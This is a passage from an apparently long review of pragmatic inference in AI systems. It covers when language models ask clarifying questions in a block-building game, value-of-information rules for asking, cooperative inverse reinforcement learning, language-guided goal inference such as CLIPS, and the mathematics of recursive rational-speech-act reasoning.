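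Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025 and since followed by newer versions. They chose these models partly because in a pilot they were less confident when an instruction was ambiguous. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1 had built about as accurately but gave top confidence ratings to everything.

In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. With complete instructions, they were right more than 95 per cent of the time and gave high confidence ratings for both speakers. With incomplete instructions, their average ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also started to guess other colours and heights with Lisa, while Claude made the usual inference about 92 per cent of the time with both speakers. When asked to compare the speakers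 at the end, the models tended to answer that Lisa had left out more, although both had left out the same amount and only the reliability of the inference differed.

The second experiment replaced the ratings with questions. A correct structure earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10. Before building, a model could give up 5 points to ask one question, and the answer was always right. Bila and colleagues added this penalty because models in a pilot without it had asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

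| Model | Questions to Pia (20 instructions) | Questions to Lisa (20 instructions) | Accuracy | Points per session, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest change in confidence between the speakers, yet it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about almost every omission, regardless of the speaker. Claude asked slightly more often when the speaker was Lisa than when it was Pia. Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detected Lisa's unreliability but failed to act on it.

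The last column applies the scoring rule to the reported averages, which changes the ranking. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points by asking questions that its score was lower. All three scored lower than a builder would if it never asked questions, always assumed a match and made no construction errors. That builder would get every complete instruction right, along with all of Pia's incomplete ones and four of Lisa's, for 80 per cent accuracy and 240 points.

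For comparison, Bila and colleagues report that the people in Mayn's study asked questions on 37.1 per cent of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5 per cent with the pragmatic one. These figures cover only the 40 of 80 builders who ever asked a question, and they include trials with complete instructions, which needed no question. All 517 questions that Mayn records were about incomplete instructions. Those 40 builders therefore asked about roughly 62 per cent of the literal speaker's omissions and 46 per cent of the pragmatic speaker's. Across all 80 builders, the rates were about 31 and 23 per cent.

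The builders also had no practical reason to ask, since they knew nobody would reply, and asking took only the effort of typing. Their questions are best read as another sign of doubt, like a low confidence rating. The fair comparison with the models is therefore the difference between speakers, not the number of questions. Builders who asked any questions asked the literal speaker about 7.4 and the pragmatic one 5.5, a difference of about two, compared with one for Claude.

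There were also few sessions. The averages and the reported total of 168 questions are consistent with four sessions per model, which would mean Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34. That is too little data to tell whether Claude was slightly sensitive to the speaker or not at all. The result for Gemini, which would have asked Lisa 48 questions and Pia 47, is clearer.

### When is it worth asking?

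Bila and colleagues don't give a rule for when a model should ask, but one follows from their scoring. Let p be the builder's confidence that its best guess is right. Building straight away earns, on average,

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

points. Asking first earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, assuming that the builder makes no mistake once it has the answer. Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, which means when p is below 0.75.

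With Pia, the inference is always right. A builder that starts with a confidence of 0.90, as in the worked example, is already above the threshold, and experience will only raise its confidence. It should never ask, because asking earns 5 points and building earns 10. With Lisa, the inference about a missing colour is right a third of the time, so building on it loses 3.3 points on average, while asking earns 5. Once the builder has learned this, it should ask about every omission.

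A builder who knew both facts from the start and built without errors would score 340 points per session. One who asked both speakers about everything would score 280. Telling the speakers apart therefore gains 60 points over asking every time and 100 over never asking.

Noticing that Lisa is careless isn't enough, though. With a careless speaker, the pragmatic listener in the worked example falls back to 0.80, which is still above the 0.75 needed to keep building without asking. Lisa's omissions are more misleading than random ones, because the missing detail usually differs from the previous one. A builder has to learn how often the inference fails, and a somewhat lower confidence rating on a four-point scale doesn't show that a model has learned this. GPT-5.1 may have doubted Lisa and still judged that a question wasn't worth asking, though with the penalties used here that would have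 been a mistake.

People seem to weigh the same considerations. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the decision using expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In the block game this is 20(1 − p), because a wrong structure scores 20 points less than a right one. Asking is better when the expected regret is more than the 5 points deducted for a question, which gives the same threshold of 0.75.

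In their first experiment, 125 people chose how to reply to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had eight drinks, people were more likely to ask whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink if both were equally likely than if the preference was fairly clear. When there were only four drinks, uncertainty made people more likely to list them all, which took little effort and was bound to include the right answer.

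A second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People rated themselves much more likely to ask for clarification when there were two cabinets than when there was one, but a third cabinet made no detectable difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this to suggest that people ask when their confidence falls below a threshold. With two equally likely cabinets, confidence is already 0.5, so a third would change nothing for someone whose threshold was around 0.75. People were also somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

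Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) build this calculation into an assistant in *Value of Information*. Their language model compares the expected benefit of the user's answer with the burden of asking for it. A fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.75, is right for only one balance of benefit and burden. Across tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method did at least as well as the best thresholds they had tuned by hand for each task.

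The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for the possibility that users may correct a mistake without being asked. In a test of household planning, it satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15 per cent better than a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many questions. When corrections were easy, it often acted first. This can be sensible. In the block game, if a builder could give up 5 points to fix a wrong structure and still earn the full 10, building first would always be at least as good as asking, because the builder would lose those 5 points only after a mistake.

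How many questions a model asks also varies with its version and the task. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long computer tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more questions than any other model tested, while GPT-5.1 asked hardly any in the block game. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of trials on one set of office tasks, but gained more per question than any other model on any of the tasks. *LHAW* and the block game differ in too many ways to show whether the newer versions have changed or the tasks call for different behaviour.

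### When a machine leaves things out

When the speaker is a machine, it's less clear that people will infer meaning from what it leaves out. In one of Mayn's experiments, people drew weaker inferences from a message when they believed ChatGPT had sent it than when they believed an adult had, although they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate very highly. They may have thought ChatGPT could choose its words carefully but not expected it to do so for their benefit.

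Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested a case where saying less is clearly useful. In their study, 114 people each monitored four simulated drones in scenes lasting about 17 seconds. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, and the person had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most or only a few of the coming problems. A voice assistant helped during the scene, but it didn't have time to mention everything.

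One group's assistant described each problem in full, in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out. The other group's assistant used a rational speech acts model of what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something the listener didn't expect. The model penalizes each utterance by the time it takes, because a longer alert can leave less time for the next one.

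People coped well with the short alerts. After a short alert, they clicked on a problem it could refer to in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 97.9 per cent after a full alert from the same assistant. Short alerts took about 1.7 seconds to say and full ones 2.8. With short alerts, people found the problem about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert. Counting from the end, they took about 0.6 seconds longer, presumably because identifying the drone took extra work.

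The 95.3 per cent figure is generous, because a short alert could refer to several problems and one correct click counted as a success. When an alert covered two problems, people caught both 70 per cent of the time. The chance of catching any particular problem fell from 97 per cent with a full alert to 73 per cent with a short alert that covered three problems.

People with the pragmatic assistant caught 85.8 per cent of all problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the other group. The advantage came mainly from scenes with a sparse briefing, where they caught 86.0 per cent and the other group caught 74.5 per cent. After a fuller briefing, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant had announced 94 per cent of the problems that the briefings left out, and the other assistant only 38 per cent. People also rated the pragmatic assistant as helpful in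 more scenes and reported no more mental effort, although one participant complained that partial answers were slower to use.

Das and colleagues note that their two assistants differed in which problems they announced and when, as well as in how much they said about each. The study therefore shows that the whole strategy worked, but not how much of the benefit came from leaving words out. People who heard "battery low" could also check the four battery readings on the screen. Even after accounting for the number displayed, those who had expected a particular problem were more likely to click on it first, so they did use what they knew.

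This differs slightly from the inference in the block example. Someone who remembers that drone 3 has a weak battery can complete "battery low" from memory alone, just as the literal listener reaches 0.80 for blue. Reasoning that the assistant would have named the drone if it had meant an unexpected one would make them more confident, like the step from 0.80 to 0.90. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of this reasoning.

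The short alerts also relied on the assistant knowing what each person knew. The researchers had written the briefings, so the assistant started with an accurate picture of the listener. An assistant in a hospital or a control room would have to estimate what its user had noticed and remembered. If it overestimated what the user knew, it would leave out details the user needed.

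## What have machines gained from interpreting guidance this way?

The drone assistant left words out for a human listener, but in most attempts to build this kind of reasoning into machines, the machine has to infer what a person wants from what they do and say. Researchers have tried this with demonstrations, with instructions and actions together, and with text alone. The machines have usually improved, although much of the improvement has come from sources other than implicature.

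### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

Research on demonstrations builds on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which defines a game for two players, a human and a robot. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches the human. In this game, both act and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both therefore gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, though the game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning.

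Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that doing a task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it. In their example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 points to the human and a paperclip 0.49. A literal demonstrator makes two staples, because they earn 1.02 points and one of each earns 1.00. The robot infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50 points. The human would have given up 0.02 points and gained about 4. The robot is a literal learner, so the whole gain comes from the human's choice.

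Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, add a robot that expects to be taught. They solve for the two players together:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

Here θ is the human's goal, s the state of the task, b the robot's belief about the goal, and β the rationality parameter. Q is the team's expected total reward if the human now does a_H and the robot does a_R. The top line describes a noisy-rational human, and the bottom line is the robot's Bayesian update on what that human does. Since Q depends on the robot's belief, an action that corrects a mistake in that belief scores well whenever a better-informed robot will be more useful later. Ho and colleagues needed a separate teaching bonus, weighted by κ, to get this effect.

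The two equations are circular because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the human's action, and that interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues start from the last move and work backwards. At each step, they look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. They assume that the human sees each of the robot's moves before responding and can estimate what the robot believes.

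They tested the method in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants tomato soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the human does nothing for a turn. A human who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers soup. A literal robot that sees the same moves fails to work out the recipe.

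With four possible recipes and a robot that started with no idea which one the human wanted, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| How reliably the human picks the best action | Literal human and literal robot | Teaching human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

These humans were simulations that behaved just as the robot's model assumed. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it can't show how much the robot's interpretation contributed.

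Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues varied the simulated human and the robot separately in a similar kitchen task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Averaged over robots trained with different models of the human, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught, even if the human made mistakes. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, success fell to about 70 per cent with a perfectly rational human and about 40 per cent with an error-prone one. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the person teaching, which bears on Milli and Dragan's case for robots that take people literally. Malik and colleagues' evidence that real people teach their robots comes from a pilot study that they call very preliminary.

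People and robots also need to settle on the same code. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who has a red button and a blue button and wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for red works equally well as pressing blue for blue, provided that both players expect it. People would presumably choose blue for blue, but a robot that had solved the game by itself might not.

### From six recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

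The early method was also very slow. At every step, the program considered rules specifying what the human would do for every possible goal, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik and colleagues avoided this search. Because the human already knows the goal, their program can directly calculate the human's best reply to a candidate plan for the robot. With three recipes, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds.

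Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which blocks belong in the house, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. A simulated human working alone completed 71 per cent of a house with 200 building actions. Together with the assistant, it completed 80 per cent and needed only 158 building actions of its own.

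The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high. The player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra height.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe this sort of behaviour as understanding pragmatic communication. But unlike Fisac and colleagues, they don't solve for a teacher and a learner together. Their model of the human imitates recorded behaviour and chooses actions based on the state of the building and the design, without tracking what the assistant believes. Breaking one block is good evidence that the wall is too high even if the player meant only to fix the wall. The assistant may benefit from any teaching the recorded players happened to do, but the reported results don't measure this effect separately.

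### Training agents to make their goals recognisable

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found an easier way to get clear demonstrations. Suppose a green block and a red block are close together, and a blue one is further away. To show "blue next to green" clearly, a teacher can move the green block to the blue one. Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red.

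The researchers taught a simulated robot arm to do this by having it practise 35 goals with three blocks. Whenever it reached a goal, it tried to infer that goal from its own movements by inverse planning, using its own action probabilities as the model of the demonstrator. It earned an extra point for guessing right, so it came to favour movements that distinguish one goal from another. When two goals could look alike, ordinary teachers gave demonstrations that fitted both 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for teachers trained this way.

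The learner could receive the same extra reward for recognising its own goals. It then watched demonstrations, guessed the goal of each, and found out from the teacher whether the guess was right. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiplied the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its accuracy at reaching them:

| Who received the extra reward | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
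|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Teacher only | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Learner only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, training the learner helped more than training the teacher, the reverse of what Ho and colleagues found in people. However, this learner interprets the teacher's movements as if they were its own, so it isn't an L1. The extra reward makes its own behaviour differ more from goal to goal. The biggest improvement, from 0.15 to 0.52, came with an ordinary teacher that was sending no message, so the improvement can't be due to implicature. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other.

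The learner in their short paper from the same year, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, comes closer. A tutor draws balls from a bucket in which most balls are purple. If the tutor keeps avoiding purple, the learner concludes that purple balls don't help with any goal. This inference depends on what the tutor could easily have done instead. But the researchers programmed it as a special rule for one toy problem, and it helped only when the tutor was trying to teach.

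### Combining instructions with actions

People usually speak and act at the same time. Someone setting a table might put out three plates and then ask, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The listener can infer from the plates how many to bring. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built to handle such requests.

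CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals, all equally likely. For each one, it works out a plan for the human and the assistant together, allowing for some mistakes. It then asks how probable the human's behaviour would be under each plan. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the calculation is:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

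Here π is the joint plan for goal g, a^h is the human's action at each step, and u is anything the human says. To score an utterance, CLIPS picks out the important steps of the plan, such as handing over a key, and considers the commands the human could form from a few of those steps. A language model then estimates how likely someone giving each command would be to use those words.

Suppose the human might want any of four gems. The request for a key has a probability of 0.4 under the plan for either the yellow or the red gem, and 0.1 under the plan for either of the others. The human's movements have a probability of 0.4 under the plan for either the yellow or the blue gem, and 0.1 for either of the others. Either kind of evidence alone leaves yellow at 0.4, tied with another gem. Multiplying the two and normalizing raises yellow to 0.64, because it is the only gem that fits both.

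Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible, so it can help before it knows the goal. In one test with two red doors, the human asked for a red door to be opened, and the assistant opened the one that led to both gems the human might want.

In Tan and colleagues' CLIPS, the assistant infers the human's plan only from what the human does and says. CLIPS assumes that this plan covers both of them, so the assistant's own actions could also be treated as evidence about it. But an assistant that had stood still so far would then conclude that the plan didn't require its help, and would go on standing still.

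The tests of CLIPS covered 30 problems in a maze with locked doors and coloured gems, and 25 household tasks. The table shows the probability that each version assigned to the true goal, and the length of its plans relative to those of CLIPS.

| Evidence used | True goal, maze | True goal, household | Plan length, maze | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
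| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Words taken literally, no goal inferred | – | – | about 1.5 | 1.48 |

In the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone was barely better than guessing among four gems, though actions helped a good deal when there was also an instruction. Interpreting the instruction as part of a plan also helped. If the human asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetched both, whereas the literal versions did not. A hundred people who judged the same maze problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgements correlated closely with those of CLIPS (0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help). GPT-4V did very badly, but it is far behind current models, so its result no longer shows what language models can do unaided.

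The researchers wrote the problems to be ambiguous in various ways, and their simulated human followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. People who phrase requests differently, or don't expect help, could be harder for CLIPS to interpret.

An earlier model shows more clearly when each kind of evidence matters. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023), 120 people watched a human and a robot cooperate in a similar maze. Half of them also read an instruction the human gave at the start.

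| Probability given to the true goal | Before any action | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The instruction usually narrowed four gems down to one or two, and later actions showed which one was the goal. By the end, people who had never seen the instruction did about as well as those who had. But for an assistant, most of the benefit comes from knowing the goal early, since there is less to help with once it is obvious.

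### Treating the team as one planner

In Fisac and colleagues' model, the human reasons about the robot's beliefs, and the robot reasons about a human who does so. CLIPS and its forerunner avoid this nested reasoning by treating the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan. This idea comes from the "Imagined We" theory of cooperation, in which each team member infers what "we" want from what "we" have been doing. Stacy, Zhao and colleagues extend the theory to communication in *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"* by treating a signal as another action that serves the shared goal. Their model outperformed several alternatives in simulations of a new task.

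Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is puzzling, because two teammates who already share a plan have no reason to tell each other about it. They defend the model as a practical approximation that saves an observer from tracking everyone's beliefs.

CLIPS also gives up most of what makes an inference an implicature. Its modeled human mentions a random selection of the important steps, which the language model puts into words, and never considers how the assistant might misunderstand. Suppose there are three red keys and the human says "the red key". A speaker who wanted the far one would probably have said so, but CLIPS can't use this, because its modeled speaker is no more likely to add detail when the words are ambiguous. It resolves the ambiguity by working out which key the plan needs. This makes CLIPS closer to a literal learner that reasons well about plans than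 to an L1. Its speaker resembles the one at α = 0 in the cookie example, who picks at random among true sentences.

A model that assumes efficient teamwork also misses deliberate signals. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, the human signaled that they wanted soup by waiting for one turn. Such a model would treat that wait as a mistake or as evidence that the human had nothing useful to do. Ying and colleagues noticed that their model's inferences could go wrong when the human stood idle for a few extra steps.

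CLIPS can't ask questions either, and it checks every goal on its list, which would be impossible if the list were very long. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant handles far more goals, but it learns only from actions.

### Language models that compare alternatives

For open-ended language, a language model can supply the list of things the speaker could have said, which modellers used to write by hand.

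*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game. The speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. For 75, the clue might be "early winter". The listener then guesses the number. The study used 100 such problems, with clues and guesses from about 700 people.

When a language model was the listener, the researchers used its own guesses as L0, then applied the standard formulas for S1 and L1 with α = 1, no costs, and alternative clues that the model had written for other numbers. This did not significantly improve accuracy. The best models already guessed about as well as people, and when they reasoned step by step, they often compared alternatives without being asked. The models also tended to put nearly all their probability on a few numbers, and L1 can't give any probability to a number that has zero probability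 under L0.

The formulas were more useful for giving clues. The model wrote 32 candidates and favoured those it would have interpreted correctly itself. With clues from Qwen3 32B, this reweighting reduced the error in people's average guesses from 15.5 points to 11.9. For example, when the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, the ordinary clue "jeans" led people to guess 84, and its replacement, "novella", led them to guess 49. Clues written by people reduced the error further, to 9.0, although these were the best of several, chosen by how well earlier participants had understood them.

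When Qwen3 32B guessed instead of people, its reweighted clues appeared to beat the human ones, with an error of 7.7 compared with 9.9. The model had chosen clues for a listener like itself, and people guessed less accurately from them than the model did. A machine that demonstrates or gives instructions could easily make the same mistake.

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the model to make the comparison itself instead of calculating it afterwards. The model first invents situations in which someone means more than they say, and discards the half it judges weakest. It then answers the rest by following a script for comparing the speaker's words with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. The researchers train the model on its successful answers with the script removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted. Finally, they use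 reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with the model as its own judge.

Training Qwen3-14B to compare a speaker's words with alternatives raised its average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning by 5.5 percentage points, to within a point of human scores on each. The researchers also ran the same training with a script that asked only for general reasoning about the speaker's meaning, which gained 3.0 points based on the reported scores. Explicit comparison with alternatives therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 5.5 points, and most of the gain came from practice with this kind of question. The advantage of explicit comparison was clearest for expressions that stand for something associated with them (4.2 points). On the other two tests, it was about the size of the sampling error or smaller.

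These results support the idea that reasoning about what a speaker could have said helps a machine understand what they meant, but they don't test guidance. The questions are short English texts with one right answer, and the model never has to act on its interpretation, apply it to a new situation or deal with the consequences of a mistake. It also doesn't see enough of any one speaker to infer whether that person chooses words carefully, which the models in Build What I Mean had trouble doing.

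Training cut the number of answers that were too literal from 30 to 15, and the number that missed the speaker's intention from 40 to 22. It did not reduce the number of conclusions that the context failed to support. The remaining errors would matter more in a robot than in a written test, where each kind of error loses one mark. A robot that takes an instruction too literally may do less than the person wanted, and one that reads too much into it may do something nobody asked for.

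## Do more levels of reasoning make communication better?

Most of the agents described so far stop at level 1, but an S2 can reason about L1, an L2 about S2, and so on indefinitely. It helps to first consider whether the extra levels improve communication between ideal agents, who reason to the same level, know that they do, and calculate perfectly. Real people may stop early, and two partners may stop at different levels.

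In the cookie example at α = 1, L0 gave "not all" a probability of 1/2 after hearing "some", and L1 gave it 3/4. If S2 knows that Alex ate all the cookies, saying "all" would make L1 certain of the truth, while saying "some" would lead L1 to give the truth a probability of only 1/4. S2 therefore says "some" one time in five, where S1 said it one time in three. Because S2 says "some" less often when Alex ate all the cookies, L2 gives "not all" a probability of 5/6 after hearing "some". The grass example follows the sequence already seen in Shafto and colleagues' teaching model.

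| Listener | "Not all", after hearing "some" | Grass forbidden, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| L1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| L2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| L3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |
| Level n | 1 − 1/(2n + 2) | 1 − 1/(2n + 3) |

In the cookie example, the first step up adds 25 percentage points, the second about 8 and the third about 4. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, then 5 to 1 and 7 to 1, with each level adding two. Either listener would need to reach level 49 to be 99 per cent sure.

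A listener can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so we also need to measure how often the listener infers the intended meaning. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) defines a "transmission index" as the probability that the learner infers what the teacher meant, averaged over everything the teacher might mean. In the cookie example, the index is 0.625 for a literal pair, in which the speaker says any true sentence. It rises to 0.75 for S1 with L1, 0.83 for S2 with L2 and 0.875 for S3 with L3. Communication between these matched pairs therefore improves with each level, but by less each time.

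### Where the updates settle

Yang and colleagues explain where such a sequence ends. A table can represent messages as rows and meanings as columns, with a 1 where the message fits the meaning and a 0 where it doesn't. If α = 1, priors are equal and messages carry no penalty, a listener divides each entry by its row's total, and a speaker divides each entry by its column's total. Alternating these two steps is called the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It settles at a fixed point, where every row and column already adds up to 1. This is the kind of stable solution that Shafto and colleagues look for.

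Yang and colleagues prove that, with as many messages as meanings, communication at the fixed point is perfect exactly when there is only one way to pair every meaning with a different message that fits it. The cookie example meets this condition. "All" is false when cookies are left, so "some" has to stand for "not all", and "all" for the state in which no cookies are left. The red and blue buttons in Fisac and colleagues' example don't meet it if neither colour has a meaning beforehand. Either button could then stand for either object, and a listener who starts with even odds still has even odds at every level.

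The result also depends on some combinations being strictly impossible. So far, nobody has walked on forbidden grass. Suppose instead that a literal walker strays onto it one time in ten. On seeing the walker take the pavement, L0 gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.64, L1 gives it 0.73 and L2 gives it 0.744. No listener at any level gets past 0.75. Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, derive the limit for any table with two rows, a b and c d:

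$$p = \frac{\sqrt{ad}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here the pavement row is 0.9 and 0.5 and the grass row is 0.1 and 0.5, so ad is nine times bc. Dividing a row or a column by its total never changes the ratio of ad to bc, so reasoning at α = 1 can't turn mildly ambiguous behaviour into a perfect signal. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of learning programs should prefer models that rule some data out completely, such as those in which measurement error has a firm maximum instead of following a bell curve.

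*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) extends the method to unequal priors and shows that it is a special case of optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) applies the method to lessons with several examples. Teacher and learner rescale their shared table before each new example, starting from the learner's current beliefs.

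### Choosing an interpretation

In a related approach called iterated best response, which Franke applied to language, listeners adopt the most likely interpretation of a message rather than holding degrees of belief about what it means. Schwarz's *RSA vs IBR* compares the two approaches on "some" and "all", starting from a speaker who says any true sentence at random.

A listener who hears "some" from this speaker should give "not all" a probability of 2/3. Under iterated best response, the listener then settles on "not all", so the next speaker uses "some" only for "not all", and further levels change nothing. In Schwarz's probabilistic version, the listener stays at 2/3, but the next speaker always picks the best word and so still uses "some" only for "not all". The next listener is then certain of "not all", so this version reaches the same result slightly later. The gradual rise from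 3/4 to 5/6 to 7/8 therefore comes from speakers who choose noisily, not from listeners who keep track of probabilities.

Schwarz prefers the probabilistic version because it is unclear what "choosing an interpretation" would mean. Someone who is two-thirds sure wouldn't accept a bet at just any odds, or act as though the matter were settled. In the block game, a builder who is two-thirds sure should ask a question, whereas one who rounded that up to certainty would build the wrong thing a third of the time.

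Extra levels can also produce new implicatures. "You may have an apple or a pear" usually means that either is allowed, although it is literally true even if only one is. Suppose a child knows at least one is allowed, and considers "only apples", "only pears" and "both" equally likely. The speaker could also say "You may have an apple" or "You may have a pear".

Schwarz traces what happens when speakers above the lowest level always choose the best sentence. After the "or" sentence, the first listener gives "both" a probability of only 1/4, because a speaker who allows both has more true sentences to choose from and so is less likely to choose "or". After "apple", the same listener gives "both" 2/5, so the next speaker never uses "or". The next listener is surprised to hear "or" and, Schwarz assumes, goes back to 1/3 for each possibility. All three sentences are now equally good for a speaker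 who allows both fruits, while one who allows only apples still does best to say "apple". So the third listener can conclude from "or" that both are allowed. Under iterated best response, the second listener already draws this conclusion.

Schwarz finds neither derivation convincing. Both fail if "only apples" is even slightly more likely than "only pears", if the speaker prefers shorter sentences, or if there are three fruits. The probabilistic one also fails if the surprised listener thinks the speaker may have made a mistake. An inference that first appears at such a high level of reasoning depends on every assumption about the agents at lower levels, and here small changes to those assumptions remove it.

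### Simulations with larger vocabularies

Yuan and colleagues tested whether recursion helps in bigger games. They randomly generated 200 tables of each size, with 10 to 50 words and the same number of meanings. Each word had a 10 per cent chance of fitting each meaning. They kept α at 1, with equal priors and no costs, and paired each speaker with the listener it reasoned about. They counted each step separately, so their 50 steps correspond to roughly 25 levels here.

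Pragmatic pairs always did better than literal ones, and accuracy rose with every added step of reasoning. Nearly all the visible gain came in the first few steps, especially with large vocabularies. Yuan and colleagues find this encouraging, because people with limited working memory could get most of the benefit from only a few steps.

People can't consider every word they know, so the researchers also tested agents that keep only the k most probable options at each step. When both partners did this, accuracy rose as k fell to two, because discarding options soon leaves each word with only one or two meanings. Accuracy was lower when k was one, because with only one option an agent may settle on a different pairing of words and meanings from its partner, and it can never recover an option it has discarded.

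Accuracy also rose with smaller k when Yuan and colleagues used real data, a table of 261 words and 128 colours from a game in which people described colours to each other. One worry is that two agents who reason this far develop a private code. Yuan and colleagues reply that a word never gains a new meaning. But it can lose meanings. In their example of five shades, "bluish" applied to three at first and only one in the end. An outsider who heard "bluish" would still think of all three.

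The simulated partners also began with identical tables. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a real speaker and listener may disagree slightly about what words mean, and leave the effect of such disagreement to later work.

### What the recursion improves

From results like these, researchers had come to assume that each round of reasoning raises the speaker's expected utility. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that it doesn't have to. The quantity that never falls is a sum of two terms:

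$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_S[V_L]$$

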